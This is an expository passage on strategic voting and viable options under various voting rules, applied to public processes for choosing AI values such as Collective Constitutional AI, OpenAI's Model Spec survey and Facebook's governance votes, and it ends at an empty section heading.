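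### Countries that depart from the law

National election results support a tendency towards two parties, with many exceptions. In 2013, Matthew Singer examined 6,745 district contests in 53 democracies and found that the top two parties generally dominated under plurality, but third parties did not vanish. The United States is the usual example of Duverger's law, but Outside the Beltway's *Duverger's Lawlessness* argues that the US party system is exceptional and describes the law as "not being much of a law".

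In Canada, several parties can survive nationally because different pairs compete in different provinces. In 1989, Palfrey considered this a minor departure from the law, since two parties still tended to compete within each province. That explanation doesn't seem to cover most exceptions elsewhere. Daniel Bochsler compared 216 parliamentary elections in nine democracies that use plurality and found in 2022 that territorial divisions accounted for only a small proportion of the departures. Some countries had one dominant party, while others had several competitive parties within the same district.

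Jean Guillaume Forand and Vikram Maheshri make a different prediction in *A Dynamic Duverger's Law*. In their model, parties decide over time whether to enter or leave politics. Plurality can have more parties than proportional representation at any given moment, but the number of parties varies less under plurality. They report extensive evidence for this lower variation.

A single vote on a constitution could leave more or fewer viable options than a national election does. Parties can campaign, merge and build local strongholds over decades, and a supporter may stay with a losing party to help it next time. Citizens choosing among drafts have less reason to stay with a losing draft if the vote won't be repeated. But without past elections to learn from, they may have little idea which draft is losing unless the organisers publish a poll.

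## Viable options under other rules and in a vote on AI values

Plurality voting tends to leave two viable options because each person has one vote and only one option can win. A vote to choose a list of principles has several winners. So did elections in Japan's parliamentary districts when each district elected several members but gave each voter one vote. Cox (1994) studied this system in *Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote* and found that with M winners, strategic voting typically leaves M + 1 candidates with any votes.

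The argument about ties extends to votes with M winners. A single vote can change the result only by deciding which option gets the last winning place, and that contest is usually between the options expected to finish in positions M and M + 1. For example, if 100 citizens have one vote each and the two most popular of five principles will be adopted, the contest for the last place is usually between the principles expected to finish second and third.

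| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | 36 | 27 | 20 | 11 | 6 |
| After supporters of S and T move | 36 | 33 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

P looks safe, so Q and R are competing for the other place. S would have to overtake both of them to win it, and T is further back. The 11 supporters of S prefer R to Q, so they switch to R, and the six supporters of T prefer Q, so they switch to Q. Only P, Q and R still have votes, and P and Q win.

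Supporters of P may also be tempted to switch, since their favourite seems to have votes to spare. But if four of them switched to R, R would have 35 votes, Q 33 and P 32, and P would lose its place. Miller points out that such switching limits itself, because the next poll shows the leader in trouble and its supporters return. By contrast, when supporters desert a trailing option, each departure makes it look weaker and encourages more people to leave.

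Cox expected exceptions and tested his predictions about them with Japanese election data. In his 1997 book *Making Votes Count*, as summarised in the unsigned student notes in Wikisum's *Cox*, M + 1 is only an upper limit. People who disagree about very little may need only two options, even under a rule that could sustain six.

Other rules change what a vote can decide, so they have different limits.

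| Rule | How many options can stay viable | Basis | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, M winners | M + 1 | Theorem | Voters know which options trail and care only about this vote |
| Two-round runoff | 3 | Theorem | As above, with two options advancing |
| Instant runoff | No fixed number | Worked examples and simulations | Voters rank all the options |
| Approval | 2 in theory, often 3 in the laboratory | Theorem and experiments | In theory, voters may mark just one option |
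| Borda | 2 in theory, often 3 in the laboratory | Theorem and experiments | In theory, preferences meet standard conditions |
| Party lists for M seats | M + 1 lists | Theorem | Voters care about seats and not about later coalitions |

### Two-round runoffs

In a two-round runoff, the two leading options go to a second vote unless one wins a majority in the first. A first-round vote can therefore decide which option takes second place, and the limit is three viable options.

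This can help a compromise such as the moderate draft B in the permissive-to-cautious profile. With a runoff, B is only two votes behind the cautious draft C for a place in the second round, where B would beat either rival. C's supporters have a reason to vote for B, since C would lose the second round to the permissive draft A, their last choice. If two of C's eight supporters switch, B reaches the second round and beats A by 14 to 9.

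Three is also an upper limit on the number of viable options in a runoff. In Bouton and Ogden's model of ethical voters, a majority can still concentrate on one option in the first round, but it has less reason to do so than under plurality. Whenever sincere voting is an equilibrium under plurality, it is the only equilibrium under a runoff, but the reverse does not hold. French-style runoffs, which admit every candidate above a certain number of votes to the second round, fall between these two rules.

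Brazil's mayoral elections offer an unusually good test of how the voting rule affects voters' choices. Municipalities with more than 200,000 voters use a runoff, and smaller ones use plurality. Municipalities just above and just below the threshold should be similar in other ways, so a sharp difference in voting between them probably comes from the rule. Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, found that plurality leads voters to desert third-placed candidates for the top two. Leal (2017), in *Eleições em dois turnos, competição política e gasto público*, gives Fujiwara's estimates.

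| Share of the vote | Plurality, just below 200,000 voters | Runoff, just above |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in third place or lower | 15% | 23% |
| Candidates in fourth place or lower | 4% | 8% |

Subtracting the second row from the first shows that third-placed candidates alone went from 11% to 15%, an increase, as the theory predicts. The effect was stronger in close elections, and Fujiwara could not explain it by differences in the number of candidates, their parties or their observable characteristics. This suggests that the effect came from how people voted rather than from who decided to stand.

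The limits on the number of viable candidates hold less well. Under plurality, 15% of voters still chose someone outside the top two. Under a runoff, candidates in fourth place or lower should have lost nearly all their votes, but their share doubled. Leal added the 2012 elections, partly because earlier estimates had often lacked statistical significance, and found a smaller increase of five percentage points for candidates in third place or lower. The effective number of candidates rose by 0.4. It averaged about 2.5 in cities with 125,000 to 200,000 voters.

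Results from other countries are harder to interpret. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (2018) covers 7,257 first-round contests in French districts, with an average of 7.8 candidates and 16.7% of the vote for third place. That third-place share is close to the figure for Brazilian cities with runoffs, but France has no comparable districts without runoffs. In Italy, towns switch from a single round to a runoff at 15,000 inhabitants. According to Bouton and Ogden, the Italian data show that plurality does not always concentrate votes more than a runoff does.

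### Instant runoff

With three options and unchanged preferences, instant runoff gives the same result as a two-round runoff. With more than three, it removes one reason to abandon an option with little support, because the ballot passes to the voter's next choice when that option is eliminated. A citizen can rank a draft with no chance of winning first without losing influence over the result, as long as that draft is eliminated early.

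Under instant-runoff voting, ranking a minor draft first can help a worse one win once the minor draft has gained enough support. *5 general voting pathologies* illustrates this with a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida. Out of 1,000 voters, 490 rank George W. Bush first, 489 Al Gore and 21 Ralph Nader. Nader is eliminated first, and enough of his ballots pass to Gore for Gore to win by 499 to 495. Now suppose 300 of Gore's supporters come to prefer Nader and rank Gore second. Gore is then eliminated first with 189 votes, 100 of his ballots pass to Bush, and Bush wins easily. Those 300 voters would have done better to keep ranking Gore first.

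So instant runoff does not have a single number of viable options. Voters can safely support an option with a few percent of the vote, but supporting one with a third may not be safe, so they need to judge which case they are in. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) used computer simulations to compare eight rules and found instant runoff the least vulnerable to strategic voting overall, with approval and Borda among the most vulnerable. The simulations measured how often strategic voting can help voters, not how many options survive it, but the result suggests that most people can safely rank their real favourite first under instant runoff.

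### Approval, Borda and Dellis's theorem

Under approval voting, a supporter of C can help A without abandoning C by marking both. Suppose all 23 citizens expect a contest between A and B, and each marks the one they prefer, plus any draft they like more than that one. A then gets 12 marks, B gets 11, and C keeps the marks of all six of its supporters. The nine BCA citizens might also mark C, because they prefer it to A, the expected winner. C would then have 15 marks and win.

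Letting voters mark several options creates another problem when the supporters of two similar options together form a majority. In an example from *5 general voting pathologies*, 35 voters like A best and B almost as much, 25 have the opposite order, and 40 want only C. If the 60 mark both A and B, those two tie and C loses. Either group can then make its favourite win by marking only that option. But if more than 20 people in each group do so, A and B both fall below 40 and C wins. Any of the three options can therefore win, depending on how far the A and B groups trust each other.

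Strategic voting has a stranger effect under the Borda rule. Suppose there are three drafts and the citizens believe that only two have a chance. If every citizen ranks their preferred draft of those two first and the other last, the third draft is in the middle of every ballot.

| Drafts that citizens believe are viable | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24 | 22 | 23 | A, C, B |
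| A and C | 16 | 23 | 30 | C, B, A |
| B and C | 23 | 26 | 20 | B, A, C |

The dismissed draft always gets 23 points, one from each citizen. The other two share 46, so one of them must have fewer than 23. The dismissed draft therefore comes second every time, so acting on the belief that it is hopeless makes that belief false. If citizens take the top two drafts in each row as the new contenders, the first row leads to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first.

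Burying can even elect an option that almost nobody wants. In another example from *5 general voting pathologies*, 97 of 100 voters rank D last, but D wins if the two large groups bury each other's favourites.

These examples seem to conflict with a theorem in *The two-party system under alternative voting procedures* (Dellis 2013), which shows that under standard assumptions about preferences, strategic voting produces a two-party system under Borda and approval as well as under plurality. According to Dellis, the result depends on voters always being able to give their first and second choices different scores. Borda requires different scores, and approval allows them because a voter can choose to mark just one option. A ballot that required everyone to mark exactly two drafts would not allow this. Cox reached a different view. Wikisum includes ballots that allow several votes in its list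 of rules that help third parties.

The theorem is about party systems, whereas the examples take the options as fixed and cover only how people vote. In the laboratory elections that Forsythe and colleagues reported in 1996, the list of candidates was also fixed, and close three-way races were common under approval and Borda but not under plurality. A public vote on a published shortlist is more like those elections than like a party system, so organisers who choose approval or Borda should expect more than two serious contenders.

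### Proportional rules

Party-list elections divide seats in proportion to votes, but votes can still be wasted because seats come in whole numbers. Suppose five groups each offer an ordered list of principles, the constitution has five places, and the lists get 45, 26, 17, 8 and 4 of 100 votes. Under the largest-remainder method, each list gets one place for every full 20 votes, and the remaining places go to the lists with the most votes left over.

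| List | Votes | Places for full 20s | Votes left over | Total places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 26 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Third | 17 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Fifth | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The fifth list's supporters get nothing, but if three of them voted for the second list, it would take the last place from the fourth. In *Strategic Voting under Proportional Representation*, Cox and Shugart (1996) found that, under methods of this kind, strategic voting limits the number of viable lists. With M places, the limit is again M + 1.

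That limit matters much more when M is small. *Strategic voting in multimember districts* (Cox, 2012) discusses the conjecture that desertion is politically significant under proportional representation only if districts have few seats, thresholds are high or some other feature makes small parties unlikely to win. A vote to choose five principles is like an election in a small district, while the limit would hardly constrain anyone in a vote to choose 50. Strategic voting can also help small parties. If a party needs 5% of the vote to win any seats, supporters of a larger ally may vote for it to keep it above the threshold.

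The M + 1 limit does not apply to proportional approval voting or the method of equal shares, because citizens can mark many principles. With five places, justified representation protects any 20 of 100 citizens who mark the same principle, so they don't need to abandon it if it trails in a poll. A group of ten has no such guarantee, so its members have a reason to mark a compromise that others might support.

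### Three designs for a public vote on AI values

A developer who wants the public to choose a model's values could put whole constitutions to a single vote. M is then 1, and if voters know how much support each draft has, two drafts will probably be viable, however many are on the ballot. Voters offered ten drafts instead of three would have more to read and might have no more real choice.

Another design gives each citizen one vote and adopts the k principles with the most votes. If five of 20 candidate principles are to be adopted, strategic voting would leave at most six viable. A principle that everyone supports may not be among them, because it may be nobody's top priority.

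The bigger problem is that a group has to spread its votes well. In the earlier example, 60 citizens support one set of five principles and 40 support another. If the 60 divide their votes evenly, each of their principles gets 12. If the 40 concentrate on three principles, those get 14, 13 and 13, and the minority wins three of the five places. If the 60 had concentrated on three principles with 20 votes each, all three would have won places. The result depends on which side is better organised, so approval ballots with a proportional rule would be better.

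The developer could also ask citizens to accept or reject each principle separately, by majority vote. Each question has only two outcomes, so voters have no trailing third option to desert. If a citizen's opinion of one principle does not depend on which others pass, voting honestly cannot hurt them. This design avoids the wasted-vote problem, but a bloc of 60 can still decide every question.

The argument fails when principles depend on each other. Suppose 23 citizens vote on whether a chatbot should state drug doses and on whether it should check the user's age before discussing them.

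| Citizens | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Doses with an age check | No doses | Doses without a check |
| 8 | Doses without a check | Doses with an age check | No doses |
| 7 | No doses | Doses with an age check | Doses without a check |

If all citizens vote for their ideal combination, doses pass by 16 to 7, but the age check fails by 15 to 8 because the seven who want no doses see no need for one. The chatbot will therefore state doses without an age check, which 15 of the 23 citizens consider the worst result. Doses with an age check would have beaten that result by 15 to 8 and a ban on doses by 16 to 7.

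Voters again have reasons to misreport their preferences. If the seven expect doses to pass, they should vote for an age check that they would otherwise reject. If the eight who want both measures expect the check to fail, they should vote against doses. If both groups do this, doses will fail and the check will pass, so the chatbot will have an age check for information it doesn't give.

Holding the votes in sequence helps because the seven can support the check once they know doses have passed. But the eight who want both measures still have to trust, when they vote on doses, that the check will follow. The organisers could instead put the three combinations on one ballot. That makes the choice clear but restores the conditions for desertion, and the number of combinations grows quickly, from eight for three linked principles to 32 for five. It seems sensible to combine only the principles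 that are clearly connected and vote on the rest one by one.

### When anyone can add a draft

Unlike draft constitutions, candidates decide whether to run. Duverger's followers argue that small parties stay out of elections because they expect voters to desert them, which reduces the number of options before anyone votes. According to Wikisum, Cox replied that this happens only where established party labels attract habitual votes and make it clear who is viable. A new party also needs money, staff and candidates, but a draft constitution doesn't, and a language model can write a hundred drafts in an afternoon.

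Under plurality, an opponent of B could submit a near-copy to split its vote. If B's nine supporters divided five to four between the two versions, A would win with eight votes. B's supporters could still unite behind one version, but a one-vote gap in a poll would do little to help them choose which. Under Borda, B's own authors would want to submit the clumsy copy B′, since it made B win. Green-Armytage's simulations fit this pattern, with losing candidates most often having a reason to withdraw under plurality and a reason to enter under Borda. Instant runoff handles near-copies in a vote, much as clone-robust methods try to in reward learning.

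A group can gain influence just by threatening to submit a draft. Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini (2016) describe a similar threat in Italian mayoral elections. In a single round, an extremist party can demand concessions from the nearest moderate by threatening to run alone and cause the moderate's defeat. With a runoff, the threat doesn't work if enough extremist voters would support that moderate in the second round. Under plurality, a group of citizens could likewise threaten to split the vote unless a larger group's drafters add a clause, and this could be blackmail or healthy bargaining depending on what the clause says.

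Somebody has to cut a hundred drafts down to a shortlist, and that person may have more influence than any voter. The majorities on the original 23 ballots form a cycle, so an organiser who knows the preferences can elect any of the three drafts by choosing the two finalists. The contest would look fair, and every ballot could be honest.

Letting citizens choose the shortlist is better, but the rule matters there too. Suppose 12 of the 23 citizens would accept A, its drafters submit four slightly different versions, and the four drafts with the most marks advance. Those 12 citizens can fill the shortlist with versions of A. Under a proportional rule for four places, any six citizens who agree on a draft are entitled to a place for it. The groups that rank A, B and C first have eight, nine and six members, so each can claim a place. Proportional selection is arguably more useful at this stage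 than at the end, because the drafts on a shortlist, unlike the principles in one constitution, do not have to be consistent with each other.

Groups could also nominate one draft each. Lin, Lu and Chen (2020), in *How Good Is a Two-Party Election Game?*, model two parties that each choose a nominee to maximise their supporters' expected benefit. A nominee who benefits society more is more likely to win. If all of each party's candidates would benefit its supporters more than any of the other party's candidates would, a stable pair of nominations always exists under two of the three formulas they tried for the probability of winning. The resulting loss of welfare is also limited.

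*A Computational Analysis of Strategic Nominations* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2023) shows that with three or more groups, a stable set of nominations may not exist. When one does exist and some further conditions hold, the stable outcome delivers at least 1/m of the best possible total welfare, where m is the number of groups. The guarantee is therefore half the best possible welfare with two groups and only a fifth with five. This is a weak reason to prefer fewer groups, because these are worst cases and a third group might bring a better draft than either of the others has.

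### Is it bad if only two drafts are viable?

Concentrating votes can prevent an unpopular winner. If 23 citizens vote honestly on ten drafts under plurality, a draft could win with four votes even though the other 19 citizens all rank it last. Deserting weak drafts makes this much less likely, because those 19 have a reason to unite behind a draft they can accept. According to Wikisum's summary of Cox's book, rules that allow few viable options favour centrist results when voters coordinate well, but can let extremists win when the centre fails to coordinate.

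A small number of viable drafts can also represent a larger number of opinions. Cox notes that several parties can back one candidate where the rules allow it, so there can be more viable parties than viable candidates. Drafts are easier to combine than candidates, since supporters of C can offer to support A if two of C's clauses are added to it.

The objection is that voters can coordinate on the wrong pair. *5 general voting pathologies* gives an example with 100 voters, 60 of whom like B best.

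| Voters | First | Second | Third | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | B | C | A |
| 36 | B | A | C | A |
| 24 | B | C | A | C |
| 25 | C | B | A | C |

Everyone believes that only A and C can win, so A wins by 51 to 49 and B gets no votes. B would beat A by 85 to 15 and C by 75 to 25.

This case is extreme, and one honest poll would show that B had 60 supporters. Polls are less helpful to a compromise that many people rank second, like the moderate draft in the permissive-to-cautious profile. A poll of first choices puts that draft last, so publishing the poll hurts its chances. Cox suggests that political elites also shape voters' expectations, largely deciding which candidates voters see as serious by choosing whom to fund and support. In a vote on an AI constitution, the developer's publicity could have the same effect on how voters see the drafts.

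Having fewer viable options therefore seems useful when it results from combining similar drafts, but harmful when it results from a mistaken or manipulated belief about what can win. A ranked ballot combines much of the support for similar drafts without citizens having to guess which one can win, although instant runoff can still eliminate the moderate draft first.

Desertion also deprives the developer of information. If the six citizens who prefer C move to A and B, the published result is 12 to 11 to 0. A developer who reads it as a measure of opinion will conclude that nobody wanted C, when 15 of the 23 citizens prefer C to the winner. The developer could ask everyone for a full ranking in a separate survey that has no effect on the result. Citizens would have little reason to misreport their rankings as long as they believed the developer would not use them in later decisions.

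## Raters, panels and open platforms instead of a public election

The 23 citizens each have one vote, a stake in the result and some idea of how the others will vote. People who help to shape real AI systems rarely have all three. Many are paid raters, and some sit on panels whose members an organiser invites or draws at random to stand in for a larger population. Platforms can also hold online votes open to any user.

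| | Paid raters | Panel | Open online vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People the developer hires | People selected to resemble a population | Any account holder who turns up |
| Each person's weight | Grows with the number of comparisons made | Usually equal, and large if the panel is small | Equal for each account, and tiny |
| Knowledge of other votes | Usually none | Whatever the organiser reveals | Often a running total |
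| Stake in the result | Mainly pay | Modest, sometimes with a fee | Often the rules of a service they use |
| Proof of identity | Payment records | The recruiter's records | An account, which may be a duplicate |
| What the sponsor controls | The options and the use of the answers | The members, the options and the rule | The options and the conditions for a binding result |

### How much one answer counts

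Misreporting can benefit a voter only if their ballot might change the result, which is less likely in a larger group. If everyone else chooses between two options at random with equal odds, one vote decides the result 17% of the time in a group of 23, 2.5% in a group of 1,001 and 0.08% in a group of a million and one. The chance is even lower when one option is a clear favourite, especially in a large group.

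The number of voters also affects how many people have to cooperate to change the winner. On the original 23 ballots, two BCA citizens can make B the Borda winner by burying C. Among 23,000 citizens with the same split of opinion, C would lead B by 1,000 points. More than 1,000 BCA citizens would then have to bury C, but fewer than 4,000, because beyond that A wins. Two panel members can arrange this privately, but more than a thousand strangers would need a campaign that the other side would hear about.

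Unlike voters in an election, raters with more free time can gain more influence by doing more work. If ten raters make 1,000 comparisons each and a hundred others make 100 each, the ten supply half the data.

Raters can't concentrate their support on two leading options, as plurality voters do, because they see no totals and so can't tell which responses are trailing across the dataset. An unpopular response therefore keeps the support of everyone who likes it.

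### Paying raters to agree

Raters may also abandon minority answers because they are paid to agree with each other. Suppose a developer, to discourage careless work, pays a ten-cent bonus whenever a rater's answer matches that of another rater drawn at random. Sixty of 100 raters prefer a direct medical answer and 40 prefer a referral. If the others answer honestly, a rater who prefers the referral can expect about four cents for saying so and six cents for choosing the direct answer. If all 40 switch, the developer will see 100 votes for the direct answer and won't know that 40 raters prefer the referral.

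Paying raters for agreement puts more pressure on them to abandon their preferred answer than the fear of wasting a vote puts on voters. Two options survive under plurality because either might win, but a rater paid for agreement earns most by giving the answer they expect to be most common, so even supporters of a close second have a reason to leave it. If raters all expect one another to choose the longer response, each earns most by choosing it too, even if few of them prefer it.

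Raters who see no totals can still guess the usual answer from the developer's instructions or from which of their answers the developer rejects. It is safer to pay the same for every answer and catch careless raters with a few questions that have a clear right answer. The developer also has to keep the disagreements it collects. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a common practice of removing or downweighting items on which raters disagree, which hides a minority's views even if all its members answered honestly.

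### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

An honest rater may still have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no view but answered anyway. Other people form a view on the spot, so the same treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". Raters with firm views may also be judging different things, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

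Random answers do limited damage. Suppose 30 of 100 raters have no opinion, and the other 70 prefer response x to response y by 40 to 30. If the 30 answer at random, x still leads by about 55 to 45. But if they all choose the longer response, and that is y, y wins by 60 to 40. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in their two datasets was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed many majority judgements of harm and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

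They recommend repeating some questions, rewording others and varying the order of the responses. Someone whose answers stay consistent probably has a real preference, though the checks won't reveal when two consistent raters understand "helpful" differently. Deciding what to do with the people who fail is harder. A developer can reasonably discard noisy measurements, but undecided people keep their vote in an election. If people with less time or education give less consistent answers, filtering will also make the group less representative.

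### What a panel of 1,000 can show

A panel can represent millions of people fairly accurately on a simple question. If a share p of n randomly drawn members support a principle, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For an even split, this is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 members and about 20 points with 23.

Panels represent small minorities less reliably. Two percent of US adults is roughly five million people, but a panel of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, and anywhere from 11 to 29 would be unsurprising. If those 20 split evenly on a question, the margin of error for the group is 22 percentage points. A panel of 23 would have no member from the group 63% of the time. An organiser can recruit 100 people from the group and count each response as one fifth, which measures the group's views more precisely without giving it more weight.

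More complicated decisions need larger samples. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats the people and issues that a developer samples as training data, and asks when a decision that suits the sample will also suit the population. For yes-or-no issues, the number of sampled answers has to grow roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the available policies, which is the largest number of issues on which those policies can produce every possible combination of answers. A more flexible set of policies is more likely to include one that fits the sample only by chance. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many answers. A thousand people may therefore be enough to choose between two drafts, but not to settle how a model should behave in every kind of conversation.

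All these figures assume random selection, and no formula corrects for people who were never eligible. Suppose 58% of adults have heard of chatbots, and 80% of them support a principle, compared with 40% of everyone else. A panel drawn only from adults who have heard of chatbots will show 80% support when the true figure is 63%, and a larger panel would not reduce that error.

### The public constitution of 2023

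Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that arranges public input into AI, asked US adults to help write a constitution for an AI system. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because such people had submitted confused statements in pilots. They expected this to introduce little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But Anthropic's own account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, shows that participants had to have both discussed generative AI recently and read news about it, which is a stricter test than having heard of ChatGPT.

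The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They added 1,127 statements to the organisers' 21 examples and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't satisfy, which left 275.

The selection rule was a form of consensus selection with two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a random member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement could pass with about 85% support in both groups, or with 95% in one and just over 76% in the other. The groups' sizes did not affect the score. If one group had 900 members and the other 100, a statement with 98% support in the larger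 group and 60% in the smaller would fail with a score of 0.59, although 94% of all participants agreed with it.

The researchers chose the cutoff to keep training predictable, not on the basis of public opinion. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 as well. Chance probably decided some of the close cases. Even if every vote went to one of the 275 surviving statements, each received only about 139 votes on average, which gives a margin of error of around eight points for overall support. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were near the cutoff.

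The researchers also merged similar statements. Leaving them in would have given some ideas extra weight, as near-copies of a response do. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and isn't sure it made the right choice. The public constitution includes neither the statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights nor the statement that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither reached consensus.

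Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution shared about half its concepts with the company's own, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public one showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully either model followed its constitution. The exercise invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", but the immediate result was a research model, and Claude at that time relied on a constitution that Anthropic's employees had compiled.

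### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI connected its exercise more closely to a document in use, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the Spec with the views of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices. They didn't vote on the Spec or read all of it.

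A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If this figure is the share of response pairs ranked the same way, random rankings would have scored 50%. The average also doesn't show how disagreement was distributed. It would be 80% if everybody disagreed with a fifth of the model's choices, but also if 60% of people agreed with all of them and the other 40% with only half. The disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

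Two procedures, neither of them a voting rule, produced the proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a language model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. This favours changes that raise average agreement, so a minority has no guaranteed share of them. In the other, a researcher drafted changes after reading people's answers. OpenAI's internal reviewers then considered the proposals alongside safety policy, product plans and risks such as mass manipulation. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included guidelines on political content.

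This process is hard to manipulate because participants can't predict how a false ranking would affect the Spec. For the same reason, they can't easily check whether their answers had the effect they wanted. OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledges that so much automation may weaken the legitimacy of the result. It had already run pilots with about 1,000 people. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes them as unrepresentative but says they influenced some changes. OpenAI's later *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of feedback.

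### Facebook's 30% threshold

Neither AI company promised to obey its participants. Facebook, however, promised that the majority's choice on a policy change would be binding if at least 30% of its users voted, and advisory otherwise.

In the first vote, in 2009, users chose between old and new policy documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009), turnout was 0.32% and about three quarters of voters chose the new documents. Facebook waived the threshold and treated the result as valid. According to The Daily Dot, another vote in June 2012 drew 342,632 people, again far short of the threshold.

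In December 2012, Facebook proposed new documents that would end user voting. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reports 589,141 votes for keeping the old documents and 79,731 for the new ones. 88% of voters rejected the change, but turnout was less than 0.07% of about a billion users. A binding result required 303 million votes, about 450 times the turnout. Facebook adopted the new documents, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. Turnout in the 2009 vote was also too low for a binding result, and the company's proposal took effect then too.

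Facebook said in its defence that it had emailed more than a billion users about the last vote and that voting on such a scale rewarded quantity over quality. Critics blamed the design. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* called the June 2012 vote a farce because Facebook had set a threshold that users would not reach. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected to both the threshold and the one-week voting period.

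The threshold also gave some users a reason not to vote. Suppose a platform has 100 users, of whom 20 oppose a change, 12 support it and the rest don't care. If all 32 vote, the result is binding and the change fails. If the 12 supporters don't vote, turnout is 20%, the vote is advisory and the company can go ahead. The platform could avoid this by making the result binding whenever one side gets the votes of, say, 15% of all users, because supporters couldn't make the opponents' win advisory by abstaining.

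Packaging the changes together further restricted users' choice. The December documents also allowed Facebook to combine its data with Instagram's and changed the rules for commercial pages. A user who liked one of these changes but wanted to keep the vote could not express both preferences.

### Several accounts, one voter

An open vote counts accounts, and one person may have several. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting from more than one account. Plurality fails this test. Suppose the 23 citizens vote online and one supporter of A also votes from two extra accounts. A's total rises from eight to ten, which beats B's nine.

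Strategyproof rules can also be vulnerable to duplicate accounts. Under random dictatorship, citizens have no reason to name anything except their favourite, but they can raise its chance of winning by voting from several accounts. With ten extra accounts, one supporter of A raises A's chance from 8/23, or 35%, to 18/33, or 55%.

Even with two options, the number of votes can't matter much under a false-name-proof rule. If another vote for A raised A's chance of winning, somebody who prefers A would cast it from a second account. So once each option has at least one vote, further votes can't help either side, and they make no difference unless extra votes for an option can hurt its chances. One false-name-proof rule adopts an option if everybody votes for it and otherwise tosses a coin, even when 22 citizens vote for one option and one votes for the other.

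In practice, organisers have to check identities instead. This is fairly easy with raters, whom the developer pays, and with panels that a recruiter assembles. In an open vote, asking for identity documents will put off honest users as well as cheats. Drawing a panel at random from a list of unchecked accounts doesn't solve the problem, since someone who controls a tenth of the accounts can expect a tenth of the seats.

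### How many hostile participants can a process survive?

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a continuing process for national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of developers and citizens decides. The committee can mark a provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. If a provision is contested, the document keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's, so people can later see who lost and whether the same group always loses.

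To test the process, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. They gave half the seats to developers, whom they assumed were all honest, and the rest to randomly drawn citizens. A run passed if at most a tenth of the constitution's provisions were harmful. The table gives the largest share of hostile citizens at which at least 95% of runs passed.

| What hostile citizens do | Share the process tolerates |
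|---|---|
| Propose harmful provisions | 55% |
| Flood the committee with false claims of disagreement | 80% |
| Half do one, half the other | 65% |

The assumption about the committee explains much of this resilience. A proposal needs 25 votes. An honest member votes for a harmful proposal 15% of the time by mistake, and a hostile member does so 95% of the time. With no hostile members, a harmful proposal gets 7.5 votes on average. Each hostile member who replaces an honest one adds 0.8, so it takes 22 to raise the average to 25. Since honest developers hold 25 seats, hostile citizens would need 22 of the other 25.

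An unlucky draw can still produce a bad committee. When 60% of citizens were hostile and proposed harmful provisions, 98% of the provisions in the median run were harmless, but more than a quarter of runs failed. Giving developers three quarters of the seats removed almost all the danger, because hostile citizens could no longer fill 22 seats. But Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this also took away much of the citizens' power.

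The simulation assumes that the threat comes from citizens and that developers protect against it. If the 25 developers were hostile, their harmful proposals would get an average of 27.5 votes by the same arithmetic, enough to pass most of them even if every citizen on the committee were honest. A backlog also built up without any hostility. The committee could handle 20 items a round, but citizens submitted 20 proposals a round plus their challenges, and after 100 rounds an average of 465 items were waiting.

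### The sponsor's control

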